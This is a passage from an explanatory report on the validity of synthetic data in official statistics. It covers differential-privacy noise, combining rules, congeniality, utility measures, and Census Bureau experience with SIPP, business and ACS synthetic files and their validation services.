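Finally, the rules require congeniality, meaning that the generator and the analysis use the same modelling assumptions. Without it, the estimate may be biased or the variance wrong, even if the analysis would have been sound on the real data.

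### Noise added for privacy

To make a generator differentially private, the agency deliberately adds noise while fitting it, and this noise is another source of error. A number ε sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

Suppose the agency adds noise with variance s² to the real mean and then generates all m datasets from the noisy value. The datasets all share the same error, so neither b nor ū includes it. Ts also fails, because U no longer accounts for all the error in the fitted value. An agency can make b include the noise in two ways.

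One solution is to make the generator "noise-aware". The agency adds the noise once, then draws parameters from a posterior distribution that accounts for both the sampling error and the known amount of noise. The parameter values now have variance U + s², so b − ū estimates U + s² instead of U, and Tf works unchanged. Anything computed from the noisy summary has the same privacy guarantee as the summary, so the agency can release as many datasets as it likes without weakening that guarantee.

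Räisä and colleagues built such a generator for categorical data, called NAPSU-MQ. It starts from counts of people with particular combinations of characteristics, adds noise to the counts, and infers which parameters could have produced the noisy counts. In their first test, they simulated 2,000 people with three yes-or-no variables, generated 100 synthetic datasets, and estimated how two of the variables affected the third. They repeated this 100 times. The 95% intervals from NAPSU-MQ contained the true coefficients close to 95% of the time. Intervals from four existing private generators, whose output the team analysed as if it were real, contained them too rarely, even at ε = 100, where there is almost no privacy. A fifth existing method, which also used combining rules, gave intervals that were much too wide. When the team analysed only a single dataset from NAPSU-MQ, without the combining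 rules, the intervals became too narrow. Removing the noise-aware model also made them too narrow, except at ε of 1 or more, where the noise was too small to matter.

The next test used 46,043 census records and measured how often the intervals contained the coefficients from the real data. NAPSU-MQ was the only method whose coverage stayed close to the stated level throughout, and at ε = 1 its intervals were not much wider than those computed without privacy protection. But it took up to ten hours to run, compared with 15 seconds for the best-known alternative. It also works only if the chosen counts include the relationships the analyst wants to study.

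The other way is to rerun the whole private procedure for each dataset. The noise then differs between datasets and contributes to b, so Tp should account for it. But each run uses part of the privacy budget. Five runs at a given ε together guarantee only 5ε, and keeping the total fixed means adding more noise to each run.

Nombo and Charest (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Datasets*, tested this approach with six publicly available generators. They simulated 1,000 samples of 10,000 records and made five synthetic copies of each sample. The table shows their results at ε = 8 for the mean of a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of this mean from one of the original samples would have a standard error of 0.01.

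| Private generator | Actual standard error | Coverage with Tp | Coverage with Ts |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPULA-SHIRLEY | 0.014 | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| DP-CTGAN | 0.076 | 94.3% | 24.6% |
| DPGAN | 1.34 | 88.1% | 0.5% |
| PATE-CTGAN | 0.075 | 79.6% | 41.1% |
| DataSynthesizer | 0.074 | 42.7% | 36.5% |

Ts did badly throughout, as expected from the algebra. Tp did well with two generators and poorly with others, and for DataSynthesizer it was only about 7% of the true variance. Nombo and Charest suggest possible reasons but say more work is needed to establish when Tp applies. Good coverage also doesn't make the data useful. DPGAN's intervals contained the true mean fairly often because its five runs differed so much that the intervals were very wide.

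COPULA-SHIRLEY performed best and was the only generator that gave nearly unbiased regression coefficients. At ε = 8, three of the others underestimated one coefficient by 72% to 85%, a bias that no combining rule can correct. The neural networks ran on default settings, so careful tuning might improve them. However, COPULA-SHIRLEY turned out not to be fully private. After finishing their experiments, Nombo and Charest found a mistake in its privacy proof, which its developers confirmed but could not repair.

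### Bayesian analysis

Some analysts want a full posterior distribution instead of an estimate and a standard error. When a dataset has missing answers, they can compute a posterior from each completed version and pool the results. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2023) proved in *On Consistent Bayesian Inference from Synthetic Data* that this also works for synthetic data if the generator and the analysis are congenial and standard large-sample conditions hold. The pooled distribution then approaches the one the real data would give as the synthetic datasets grow in both size and number.

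The size matters because pooling counts the synthetic sampling error twice. For a mean, each posterior has a variance of about σ²/k, and the centres of the posteriors vary by σ²/n + σ²/k. The pooled variance is therefore

σ²/n + 2σ²/k

The correct variance is σ²/n. When k = n, the pooled distribution has three times that variance, so it is about 1.7 times as wide as it should be. It is 18% too wide when k = 5n and 5% too wide when k = 20n. In their simulations, Räisä and colleagues found the approximation decent when the synthetic datasets were five times the size of the real one, and rather good at twenty times. Missing-data problems don't require such large synthetic datasets, because the analyst still has the real answers people gave.

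When the synthetic datasets are larger, the analyst needs more of them, because each posterior narrows as k grows, and a few narrow posteriors pooled together form separate spikes instead of a smooth curve. Several of the simulations used 400 datasets. For a normal mean, an analyst with smaller datasets can subtract the average variance of the individual posteriors from the pooled variance, then divide by 1 + n/k. When k = n, this gives (3σ²/n − σ²/n)/2 = σ²/n, the correct value. The subtraction serves the same purpose as the −ū in Tf.

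## Why can synthetic data be valid for one analysis and wrong for another?

A generator reproduces the relationships its builders included, but a later analysis may depend on one they left out. The same file can then give a correct average and a wrong answer about a subgroup, both with narrow confidence intervals. The validity of an analysis depends on its congeniality with the generator, meaning how compatible their statistical assumptions are. The rules for combining estimates from multiple synthetic datasets are derived by assuming this compatibility.

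### When a generator suits an analysis

*Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input* (Meng, 1994) introduced the idea of uncongeniality for surveys with missing answers. An analysis is uncongenial to the model that filled in the missing answers if its procedure does not follow from that model. As the statistician Jared Murray explains, multiple imputation was a way for an agency to fill in the blanks once and support a wide range of analyses by other people. The problem arises because the agency has to choose its model before it knows which analyses those people will run.

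Xie and Meng (2017), in *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective*, give two conditions under which pooling a very large number of imputations produces the same mean and variance as a Bayesian analysis of the answers people actually gave. First, there must be a Bayesian model whose posterior mean and variance equal the analyst's estimate and its variance for any completed dataset. Second, that model must predict the missing answers exactly as the agency's model does. For synthetic data, Räisä and colleagues instead require that the agency's assumptions and the analyst's give the same posterior distribution for the estimand when both are applied to the real data, and also when both are applied to any synthetic dataset.

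Congeniality depends on the analyst's procedure as well as the model. In Xie and Meng's example, the agency and the analyst both believe a variable follows a bell curve. The agency's model is congenial to an analyst who estimates the centre with the sample mean, but not to one who uses the median.

The generator's centre has variance σ²/n, and the median of k synthetic draws adds a further variance of about 1.57σ²/k. The correction factor 1 + k/n would be right if both terms included the 1.57, but only the second does. When k = n, the corrected variance is therefore 22% too large, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true centre about 97% of the time.

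That error is conservative. Loong and Rubin (2017), in *Multiply-Imputed Synthetic Data*, warn of a larger one. If an agency uses information about the survey's design to generate the data but doesn't release that information, users may get intervals that are far too wide.

Other mismatches bias the estimate itself. A few high earners usually pull mean income above median income. If a generator draws incomes from a bell curve with the right mean, the synthetic median will equal that mean, so the synthetic mean is right but the synthetic median is too high.

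Drechsler and Haensch explain why agencies should prefer a generator that is richer than the analysis. An unnecessary predictor may add some variance but does not cause bias. If the agency omits an important predictor, its relationship with the synthetic variable will be too weak in the released file, which will bias every analysis that depends on that relationship.

### A missing interaction

Suppose a training course raises income by 3 (in thousands) in group A and by 1 in group B. The groups are equally large, and half the people in each take the course. The agency has n = 10,000 real records and generates incomes from this model:

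income = a + b × course + c × group + random error

Here "course" and "group" are each 0 or 1. The model lets average income differ between the groups but has only one course effect, b. For the effect to differ too, the model would need an interaction term, which multiplies course by group. Without that term, the best-fitting b is about 2, so the generator gives both groups an effect of about 2.

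The average effect in the synthetic file is correct, but the effect is too small in group A and twice the true size in group B. The table shows the intervals that ordinary software would report if the fitted b were exactly 2 and incomes had a standard deviation of 5 around their predicted values.

| Synthetic records (k) | Average effect (truth: 2) | Effect in either group (truth: 3 or 1) |
|---|---|---|
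| 1,000 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.94 to 2.06 | 1.91 to 2.09 |

More records only make the wrong answers more precise. Correcting the standard error for synthesis widens the subgroup interval at k = 10,000 to about 1.6–2.4, which still excludes both true effects. Releasing several datasets doesn't help either, because they all come from the same model. Xie and Meng prove that doubling the usual variance estimate for missing data protects coverage under any degree of uncongeniality, but they assume that the agency's own model is approximately valid, which isn't true here.

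Even the correct average depends on the equal numbers. If half of group A but only a tenth of group B took the course, least squares would weight each group's effect by p(1 − p), where p is the share who took it. The weights would be 0.25 and 0.09, and b would be

(0.25 × 3 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.34 ≈ 2.5

The synthetic file would then overstate the average effect across the two groups, which is still 2.

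An analyst who suspects that the groups differ can test for an interaction, but the synthetic data contain none beyond chance. The test will therefore tend to support the agency's mistaken assumption that the groups don't differ. Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2016) warn in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* that an agency can falsely reassure analysts in this way if it builds the generator around the model it expects them to use.

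Including the interaction would have done little harm, even if the course had raised income by 2 in both groups. In this balanced example, a generator with the extra term would have estimated the average effect just as precisely as one without it. Its estimates for the separate groups would still have been unbiased, though their standard errors would have been about 1.4 times as large.

An agency cannot include every possible interaction, though. Thirty variables form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and Drechsler and Haensch report that regressions with many categorical predictors often become impossible to fit. Decision trees can find some interactions that the agency didn't specify. But trees and neural networks also simplify, and they may lose a relationship that an analyst needs. Turner and colleagues cite research in which time series from generative adversarial networks led to spurious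 findings and sometimes reversed the direction of an effect.

### Two ways to measure usefulness

Agencies measure two kinds of utility in synthetic files. General utility is how closely the whole file resembles the real one, and specific utility is how closely the results of a particular analysis match between the two files.

A common measure of general utility is the propensity-score mean squared error, or pMSE. The agency puts the n real and k synthetic records into one file of N = n + k rows. It then fits a model that estimates, for each row, the probability p̂ᵢ that the row is synthetic. If nothing distinguishes the two sources, every p̂ᵢ is close to c = k/N, the overall share of synthetic rows. The score is

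pMSE = Σ(p̂ᵢ − c)² / N

When k = n, the score is 0 if every probability is one half and 0.25 if the model identifies every row with certainty. Even a correct generator scores slightly above 0, because two files always differ by chance. Snoke and colleagues worked out that, for a logistic regression with d coefficients and k = n, a correct generator's expected score is (d − 1)/(8N). Dividing the actual score by this number gives the pMSE ratio, which is about 1 for a correct generator. In their simulations with ten correlated variables, a generator that ignored the correlations had a ratio of about 21 when each correlation was 0.1 and about 158 when each was 0.9.

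For specific utility, a standard measure is the overlap between the confidence intervals from the real and synthetic data. If L is the length of the part they share, and w₁ and w₂ are their widths, then

overlap = ½(L/w₁ + L/w₂)

Identical intervals score 1. If the intervals do not meet, L is minus the gap between them, so the score is negative. In the course example with k = n = 10,000, the real interval for group A would be about 2.7 to 3.3 and the synthetic one about 1.7 to 2.3, which gives an overlap of −0.8. For the average effect, the overlap would be close to 1.

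The pMSE could easily miss this failure. The generator reproduces average income, the income difference between people who did and didn't take the course, and the difference between the groups. A propensity model that uses each variable and every pair of variables therefore couldn't tell the real and synthetic files apart, and the ratio would be about 1. The model would detect the problem only if it included a term combining income, course and group. *Assessing, visualizing and improving the utility of synthetic data* (2021) explains that, for categorical variables, comparing all the two-way tables is equivalent to fitting a propensity model with pairwise interactions, comparing all the three-way tables is equivalent to including three-way interactions, and so on.

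Snoke and colleagues found a similar failure in data from the 2013 Scottish Health Survey, which had 8,721 records and 15 variables. They made one synthetic file by sampling each variable separately, which destroyed every relationship between variables. A propensity model without interactions gave this file a ratio of 1.30, hardly worse than the 1.15 and 1.19 for two serious attempts at synthesis, so an agency that relied on this score would have had little warning. Adding pairwise interactions to the model raised the file's ratio to 18.5. In four regressions on mental health, the file's median interval overlap was between 0.28 and 0.59.

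They also synthesised 40,857 Edinburgh household records from the 1901 census, using three generators. One used decision trees and the other two used parametric models. Only one of the parametric generators first transformed the numerical variables according to their ranks.

| Measure | Trees | Parametric, ranks | Parametric, untransformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMSE ratio, logistic model | 7.9 | 67.3 | 11.4 |
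| pMSE ratio, tree model | 3.6 | 11.2 | 33.9 |
| Median overlap, work status | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Median overlap, disability | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Median overlap, number of rooms | 0.68 | −0.53 | 0.57 |

The tree generator had the best general scores but the worst overlap in two of the three regressions, so ranking generators by general score can give a different order from ranking them by overlap. None of its general scores was good, though, so the health survey is better evidence that a file with a good general score can still give poor results.

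Specific utility can also be misleading. The generator without the rank transformation produced negative numbers for household size and rooms, yet it did well on the regressions for work status and disability, which closely matched models already built into the parametric generators. Snoke and colleagues recommend using both general and specific utility measures, along with plots of each variable.

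The measures have other weaknesses. Drechsler and Haensch note that pMSE depends heavily on the choice of propensity model, and that in very large files even a tiny bias leaves no overlap between intervals. Combining measures can also hide a failure. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) averages two scores for tables with one for regression coefficients. A file that scored 0.95 on both kinds of table and 0.20 on the coefficients would still average 0.70.

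Computer scientists have reached similar conclusions about general scores. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) finds that close statistical resemblance to real data does not guarantee good performance on a later task. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to differentially private synthetic data, advises users to test the data for their specific purpose. For example, the standard measures for tables are not enough if that purpose depends on how rows follow one another in time.

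### Validity for a stated set of analyses

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, make the intended analyses part of the definition of validity. Let S be the real dataset, S̃ the synthetic one, and F the family of analyses that users want to run. The synthetic data are valid for F if, with high probability,

f(S̃) ≈ f(S) for every analysis f in F

This definition compares the synthetic data with the real sample, not with the population, so standard errors computed from a file that meets it may still need the corrections described earlier.

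The data holder can check validity by running the same analyses on the real and synthetic files. If the checks cover exactly the analyses in F, they show whether the synthetic data is valid for those analyses, but the data holder then has all the real results and could release those instead. Kulynych and colleagues conclude that this largely defeats the purpose of sharing synthetic data. If the checks cover other analyses, the data holder needs a mathematical argument linking them to the intended ones. Such arguments exist for some simple cases. For example, errors in tables of a few variables limit how far the loss of a logistic regression can differ between the two files. Such limits are hard to derive for more complex analyses.

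Their objection is strongest when F is a short list. But F can also be very large and still easy to describe. With 20 numerical variables, there are more than 10 million ways to choose an outcome and a set of predictors for a linear regression. A synthetic file that matches the 20 means and the 210 variances and covariances gives the right coefficients for all of them, so nobody has to test them one by one. The data holder could publish those 230 numbers instead, but a file of records lets people use familiar software. For categorical data, some specialised generators guarantee accuracy for a chosen set of tables. Kulynych and colleagues recommend them over general-purpose methods such as diffusion models, which usually have no such guarantee.

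Privacy limits how large F can be. Anyone who knows how many of fifty patients are sick, and how many are sick when Anna is left out, can tell whether Anna is sick. Approximate counts can hide her answer, but an attacker can combine many of them. Kulynych and colleagues cite Dinur and Nissim (2003), who showed that an attacker can reconstruct most people's secret values from sufficiently accurate answers to a number of questions roughly proportional to n. A synthetic file that guarantees accurate answers to all those questions gives away the same information, even if no row matches a real person. Differential privacy lets an agency choose a balance between accuracy and protection, but it does not remove the tradeoff.

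The limit applies only when a file must be both accurate and private. If someone generates exercises from published mathematics textbooks, there is no confidential record to protect, so the number of valid analyses depends only on how good the generator is, although congeniality is still a problem.

Kulynych and colleagues contrast two public projects. The US Census Bureau designed its privacy-protecting procedure for the 2020 census to preserve selected statistics, including the population counts used to draw voting districts. Users can be fairly sure of results for those statistics, although the method has drawn substantial criticism. The European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health records, is meant to serve epidemiology, drug development, health planning and many other uses, so nobody can list all the analyses in advance. For such broad uses, Kulynych and colleagues recommend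 secure computing environments or controlled access to the real data whenever validity is essential.

### Repeating six health studies

In *Can Synthetic Data Reproduce Real-World Findings in Epidemiology?*, Kapar, Günther and colleagues (2025) repeated the analyses of six published health studies on synthetic data. Their generator, adversarial random forests, uses decision trees to divide the real records into small groups in which the variables are roughly independent, then draws each variable separately within a group. They trained the generator 100 times on each study's data and drew 20 datasets each time, for a total of 2,000 per study.

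The team also tested, for two of the studies, whether generating data for a narrower purpose improves the results. In general synthesis, the generator reproduced all the original variables, and the team calculated any derived variables afterwards. In task-specific synthesis, the team calculated the derived variables first and gave the generator only the variables the analysis needed.

| Analysis | Participants | Variables, general | Variables, task-specific | Mean overlap, general | Mean overlap, task-specific |
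|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors associated with loneliness | 113,527 | 47 | 9 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Risk of type 1 diabetes | 101,570 | 19 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The loneliness study added up questionnaire answers to get total scores for loneliness, depression and anxiety. The spread of a total depends on the correlations between all its items, so small errors in many correlations can produce a large error in the spread. Task-specific synthesis avoided this by generating the totals directly. In the diabetes study, the rule for identifying cases combined five variables and depended on which values were missing. Only 371 participants met it, so small errors in those variables could easily change who counted as a case.

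Kapar and colleagues judge the results favourably overall and report that the synthetic data consistently agreed with the original findings. In the main analyses of three other studies, mean overlap ranged from 0.79 to 0.86. The study with an overlap of 0.79 had only 262 participants and 28 variables, while the loneliness study had more than 100,000 participants and an overlap of 0.29. Small samples have wide intervals, which overlap more easily, so the loneliness study's low overlap may reflect a fairly small difference in the estimates.

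The study is better evidence about estimates than about standard errors, because the synthetic intervals came from the spread of results across all 2,000 datasets, which someone with a single file cannot see. Kapar and colleagues recommend task-specific synthesis where possible, but acknowledge that a data holder preparing files for other people may not be able to do it.

### Can one public file serve everyone?

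In their July 2026 discussion paper, Turner and colleagues at Statistics Netherlands argue that a public synthetic file for all purposes is "currently unattainable" for statistical offices. An office cannot build a generator that is congenial to analyses it has not foreseen. It could check each analysis against the real data, but that would remove the reason for making the file. Turner and colleagues also ask what a file validated for one kind of regression would add if the office could simply send users the regression results.

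They do report a case in which synthetic data saved time. Researchers wanted to study health survey data from Canada and Austria together without pooling the real records. They analysed synthetic data made with decision trees, and separately used a federated method, which analyses each country's data without moving them. The two approaches gave consistent results, but the synthetic one took a month to set up and the federated one took a year and a half. The analysis was a regression with a limited set of interactions, so the case is better evidence for synthetic data made for a known purpose than for an all-purpose file.

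The argument against an all-purpose file is convincing if users expect every result to be valid, but many synthetic files are released without that claim. A project led by Statistics Netherlands produced public files based on the EU's survey of income and living conditions. People can use these files for training, or to write code while they wait for access to more detailed data. Drechsler and Haensch find that most applications are of this kind, and that even when users never get access to the real data, the data holder typically offers to run their final analysis on it. They consider valid standard errors less important in such cases. Kulynych and colleagues also accept synthetic data for exploration, as long as users know the results come with no guarantee.

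A final run on the real data, or a verification server that compares the synthetic and real results, can expose a pattern that exists only in the synthetic file. But neither will reveal a real pattern that the generator left out unless the analyst thinks to test for it. Someone exploring the synthetic course data would see the same effect in both groups, and might never request the analysis of the real data that would show a threefold difference.

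## What did agencies find when synthetic results were checked against the real data?

The US Census Bureau has published synthetic versions of two confidential databases, one about people and one about businesses, and has offered to rerun users' analyses on the real records. In the best-documented comparison, medians and simple regressions were mostly similar in the synthetic and real data, but about a third of the regression findings in the real data were missing from the synthetic data.

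### The SIPP Synthetic Beta

The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) asks US households about their work, income and benefits. The Census Bureau linked the answers to tax and Social Security records. The combined file was too revealing to publish, so the bureau created a synthetic substitute, the SIPP Synthetic Beta. It produced three versions between 2003 and 2005 without releasing them, then opened a later one to limited public access in 2006 (Abowd and Vilhuber 2013). The current version dates from 2018 and covers about 783,000 people.

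The generator synthesizes more than 600 variables one at a time. Staff estimated each model on the real records, but drew each new value using the synthetic values already generated for that person, which kept the record consistent. They did this four times, so users get four datasets (m = 4). Earlier versions kept the real values of a handful of variables, but in the current version every value is synthetic, and so is the pattern of missing answers.

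*A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?* (Stanley and Totty, 2024) compares more than 500 statistics computed on both the synthetic and the confidential file. Stanley and Totty work at the Census Bureau and had helped run its validation service. They chose common uses of the data, including several published studies. The median difference between the two files was 8% for descriptive statistics and 24% for regression results. Without one analysis of disability insurance, the regression figure falls to 12%.

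They also compared the conclusions a researcher would draw from 94 regression coefficients.

| Result | Share of coefficients |
|---|---|
| Same sign in both files | 79% |
| Same conclusion from a significance test | 63% |
| Significant in the real data only | 33% |
| Significant in the synthetic data only | 2% |
| Significant in both, with opposite signs | 2% |
| The two 95% intervals overlap at all | 52% |
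| Synthetic interval contains the real-data estimate | 35% |

The last figure is much worse than it may look. The combining rule used for the synthetic intervals allows for both sampling error and synthesis error, but a synthetic estimate differs from the real-data estimate only by synthesis error. With a correct generator, the intervals should therefore contain the real-data estimate more than 95% of the time. They were also about twice as wide as the real-data intervals on average. Bias in the generator, which no combining rule can measure, is the most likely explanation for most of the misses.

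Of the 35 coefficients that led to a different conclusion, 31 were significant in the real data but not in the synthetic data, so a researcher using this file was far more likely to miss a real relationship than to find a false one.

Some of the individual analyses show where the relationships went.

| Analysis | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of eligibility for the Vietnam draft on later earnings | −11.4% | −11.7% |
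| Extra earnings with an advanced degree, compared with no high school diploma | 328% | 453% |
| Return to a year of schooling, ordinary regression | 11–13% | 13–16% |
| Return to a year of schooling, using quarter of birth | 22% | 11–13%, not significant |
| Return to a year of schooling, following the same people over time | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Effect of a higher minimum wage on teenagers' wages | Positive | None found |

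Economists use quarter of birth to find differences in schooling that are unrelated to ability. Children born early in the year start school at an older age, so they reach the legal leaving age after less schooling. This link between quarter of birth and schooling is weak even in the real data, and the generator did not reproduce it.

The minimum wage result failed for another reason. Stanley and Totty merged each state's minimum wage into the file after synthesis, as an outside researcher would. The generator had never used that variable, so its models did not preserve the variable's relationship with wages. Analyses that followed people over time probably did badly because the bureau had modelled each year's earnings level, not the change from one year to the next.

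Small errors also grew when users added variables together. The share of people with positive earnings in any single month differed between the files by at most 2.5 percentage points, but over a full year the share was 68% in the real data and 75% in the synthetic data.

Researchers who rely on the synthetic file alone can miss patterns in the real data. For example, Bertrand and colleagues (2015) studied the share of household income that wives earn. In the real data, the number of couples drops sharply just past the point where the wife earns half. The synthetic file had no such drop, and the team found it only when the bureau ran their code on the confidential records.

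### The Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database

The Census Bureau's *Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database* page describes an experimental product with 21 million establishment records from 1976 to 2000. The records give each establishment's employment, payroll, industry, and years of opening and closing. According to *Towards Unrestricted Public Use Business Microdata* (Kinney, Reiter and colleagues, 2011), these were the first business microdata released publicly in the United States.

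Before the release, staff compared the real and synthetic files on statistics that the bureau's subject experts had chosen, including total employment over time, jobs created each year, and payroll by industry. For privacy, they checked that large synthetic employment figures were not too close to the real ones, and that establishments with the same synthetic opening year had a variety of real opening years. Reiter, who helped build the file, points out that staff checked privacy one variable at a time, assumed an attacker would have no outside knowledge, and produced no numerical measure of risk.

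The evidence on accuracy is thinner for this file than for the SIPP file, because agreement on national totals is little evidence that more detailed analyses are accurate. The Census Bureau's *Analytic Validity* page acknowledges that relationships in this file may not match those in the confidential data, and that checking them all has not been feasible.

### How users check a result

In a validation service, the agency runs the user's analysis on the confidential data and returns a protected version of the result. The Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* page describes the procedure. A researcher applies with a short project description and a list of variables, and the bureau decides only whether the file can support the project. The researcher then downloads the synthetic files, writes the analysis in one of two statistical languages, and tests it until it runs without errors. They submit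 the program, its results on the synthetic data, and a memo listing the output they want. Staff run the program on the confidential file, review the results for disclosure risks, and email whatever they approve. A simple request can take as little as seven working days, but small samples or faulty code can cause long delays.

A verification server gives the user less information. The user requests an estimate, such as a regression coefficient, and the server computes it on both the real and the synthetic data. It returns only a measure of how closely the two results agree, such as the overlap between their confidence intervals. A user with a high score can trust the synthetic estimate without seeing the real one.

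Both kinds of service reveal something about the confidential data each time they answer. Averages from a validation service allow the same subtraction as the counts of sick patients with and without Anna. If 20 people in a village have an average income of 50,000, and the average without the mayor is 48,000, the mayor's income is

20 × 50,000 − 19 × 48,000 = 88,000

If the service rounds both averages to the nearest thousand, the mayor's income could be between about 68,500 and 107,500, but queries about other groups could narrow that range.

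Verification scores leak information too. If two intervals have the same width w and their centres are a distance d apart, their overlap is 1 − d/w. A user who has a synthetic interval of width 4 and receives a score of 0.75 can work out that the real estimate is 1 unit away from the synthetic one. Yes-or-no answers only slow this down. Suppose a server reports whether the real figure is within a tolerance of the synthetic one, and the user chooses the tolerance. If the gap could be anything up to $100,000, each answer can halve the range of possible gaps, so ten answers narrow it to about $100.

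Agencies therefore limit what users can ask. For the SIPP file, the Census Bureau caps output per project, requires rounding, and recommends that researchers submit only their final results. Reiter describes research on differentially private verification, which adds noise to each score so that the agency can control the total leakage. As with private generators, giving more answers requires either weaker privacy or more noise in each answer.

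Staff time is another limit. Stanley and Totty report in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research* that employees vetted and ran users' code for the SIPP file and reviewed the output by hand, and that programs often broke because of missing files or conflicting software versions. They think the Census Bureau could automate much of this work, but doubt that the existing service could support many more users. For the business database, the bureau's *Validating Results* page warns of large delays.

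A researcher who can rerun an analysis on the real data without limit may keep adjusting it until something becomes significant. Stanley and Totty suggest that restricting validation makes this harder, because researchers have to settle on their code before seeing any real results and can submit only a few requests.

### Files for a narrower purpose

Some data holders don't promise a general-purpose file. The Scottish Longitudinal Study, one of the UK Longitudinal Studies for which Raab and colleagues developed their correction, provides a separate synthetic file for each research question, with only the variables the project needs. The generator then has far fewer relationships to capture, and the people who run it know which ones matter. Task-specific synthesis improved Kapar and colleagues' results for the same reason. Researchers run the final analysis on the real data, so an error in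 the synthetic file wastes their time but need not reach a publication.

Drechsler and Haensch write that the synthetic files for EU-SILC, the EU income survey, were not intended for valid inference. They are for training and writing code, where the variable names, categories and general structure matter more than the accuracy of a regression coefficient. The project began producing the files in 2015, and anyone can download them from the website of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

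Tax records need a more ambitious design because they are valuable for policy analysis but few people can see them. *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (Hu and Bowen, 2023) notes that access to some US federal data requires citizenship, a research proposal, an extensive background check, and work in a secure computing environment. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has been developing synthetic individual tax returns for the Internal Revenue Service. The project combines a public synthetic file with a validation server, so that researchers can develop an analysis on the synthetic file and obtain protected results from the server.

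### The plan for the American Community Survey

The American Community Survey is the Census Bureau's main source of detailed population and housing data, and its public microdata have far more users than the two synthetic products. By 2017, bureau researchers were experimenting with synthetic versions of the survey's housing variables. In May 2021, the bureau told a conference of data users that it planned to replace the public microdata with fully synthetic data within about three years.

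Many users objected. *A Threat to the ACS from the Bureau Itself*, posted the day after the presentation, argued that synthetic data preserve only the relationships built into the model, and so are poorly suited to making unexpected discoveries or studying small groups. IPUMS, which distributes census microdata to researchers, warned that the generator would probably treat people individually, making it impossible to study relationships between household members. It also argued that validation would rule out exploratory work on the real data and would probably be unworkable at that scale. *The shortcomings of synthetic census microdata* accepted that the bureau's confidentiality concerns were valid, but described the plan as a threat to a cornerstone of the country's scientific infrastructure.

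The Census Bureau replied in *What Are Synthetic Data?* that it had made no decision and wanted users' feedback. In December 2022, it wrote in *Disclosure Avoidance Protections for the American Community Survey* that the science did not yet exist to give the survey a formal privacy guarantee, such as differential privacy. The bureau was still studying a fully synthetic file, paired with a validation service, that could eventually replace the public microdata and might offer finer geographic detail.

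Researchers at the bureau later built a prototype generator based on decision trees, which Freiman, Totty and Dajani describe in *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*. To address the concern about households, it generates a few important characteristics of a household's members together, such as the ages of a couple and their children. It generates the rest separately, because there are too few similar households to model everything at once.

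They tested the prototype on about 1,700 modelled statistics. They could not compute almost 300 of these from the existing public file because the bureau had grouped or capped some of the values. For the rest, the synthetic data led to the same conclusion about sign and significance as the internal data 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the public file.

The second figure provides a baseline that the SIPP comparison lacks, since ordinary public data do not match the confidential records perfectly either. The synthetic file led to a different conclusion from the confidential records in 10% of cases, compared with 6% for the public data. It may have scored better than the SIPP file's 63% because it was made with decision trees, as Stanley and Totty had predicted, but the test was also different. The American Community Survey does not follow the same people from year to year, so the test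 could not include the within-person analyses that failed most often in the SIPP file.

To test privacy, the team also found real households that an intruder could identify by matching the internal data to other files. They trained the generator with and without those households, and counted how many had at least one similar synthetic record in the same state. The share with a similar record differed by no more than 1.1 percentage points between the two versions in any of the three states studied. A similar record was therefore not strong evidence that a household was in the real data.

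A policy change then stopped the bureau from using this approach for official products. On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) order took effect for the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the order bans "noise infusion" in new products and counts synthetic data as a form of it. The bureau may now protect its statistics only by coarsening them, such as by grouping ages into ranges, or, as a last resort, by withholding them. It expects to complete the change for the American Community Survey by 2029.

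The bureau presents the order as a response to concerns that added noise had made its statistics less accurate and less trusted. APDU, an association of data users, argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that the older methods do not guarantee greater accuracy and could remove much of the detail about rural areas and small groups. It adds that some critics of the bureau's earlier noise methods are worried about the order too. Hart reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) that bureau leaders told a conference in August that they were not discontinuing any data products.

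The prototype's results support part of each side's argument. Coarsening had already made hundreds of analyses impossible, and using it more will probably rule out others. But users can see when an age group is too broad for their question, while the relationships lost from a synthetic file are hidden from them.

The order does not apply to products the bureau has already published, so the two older synthetic files can remain available. In September 2026, the SIPP page still offered both the data and validation. The business database was still online in June, and its guidance, last revised in February 2025, encouraged users to request validation before publishing. The future of both products is less certain. The bureau had been working on a differentially private business file that would extend beyond 2000, but the order seems to prohibit releasing it as an official product. However, Brookings'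 *What's the noise?* distinguishes official releases from research products, and the bureau has not settled many details of how it will apply the order.

The order does not cover the Internal Revenue Service, so it does not directly prevent the release of synthetic tax data. But in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen see risks for tax research and argue that the order moves the Census Bureau's protections closer to the standards of the 1980 census.

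### Which results held up without a check?

In the SIPP comparison, medians were nearly identical in the two files. Means were less reliable because they depend on extreme values, which synthesis tends to disturb. Regressions usually produced similar results if they compared different people and used only variables already in the file. Stanley and Totty conclude that synthetic data could be used on its own for some analyses of these kinds. The bureau is stricter and strongly urges researchers not to publish any result from the synthetic file without validation.

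Users may struggle to tell which analyses of the synthetic data are valid. Stanley and Totty recommend that agencies describe their generators so that researchers can judge whether an analysis is congenial. Yet the bureau withheld many details of the SIPP generator to prevent anyone from reconstructing the original records.

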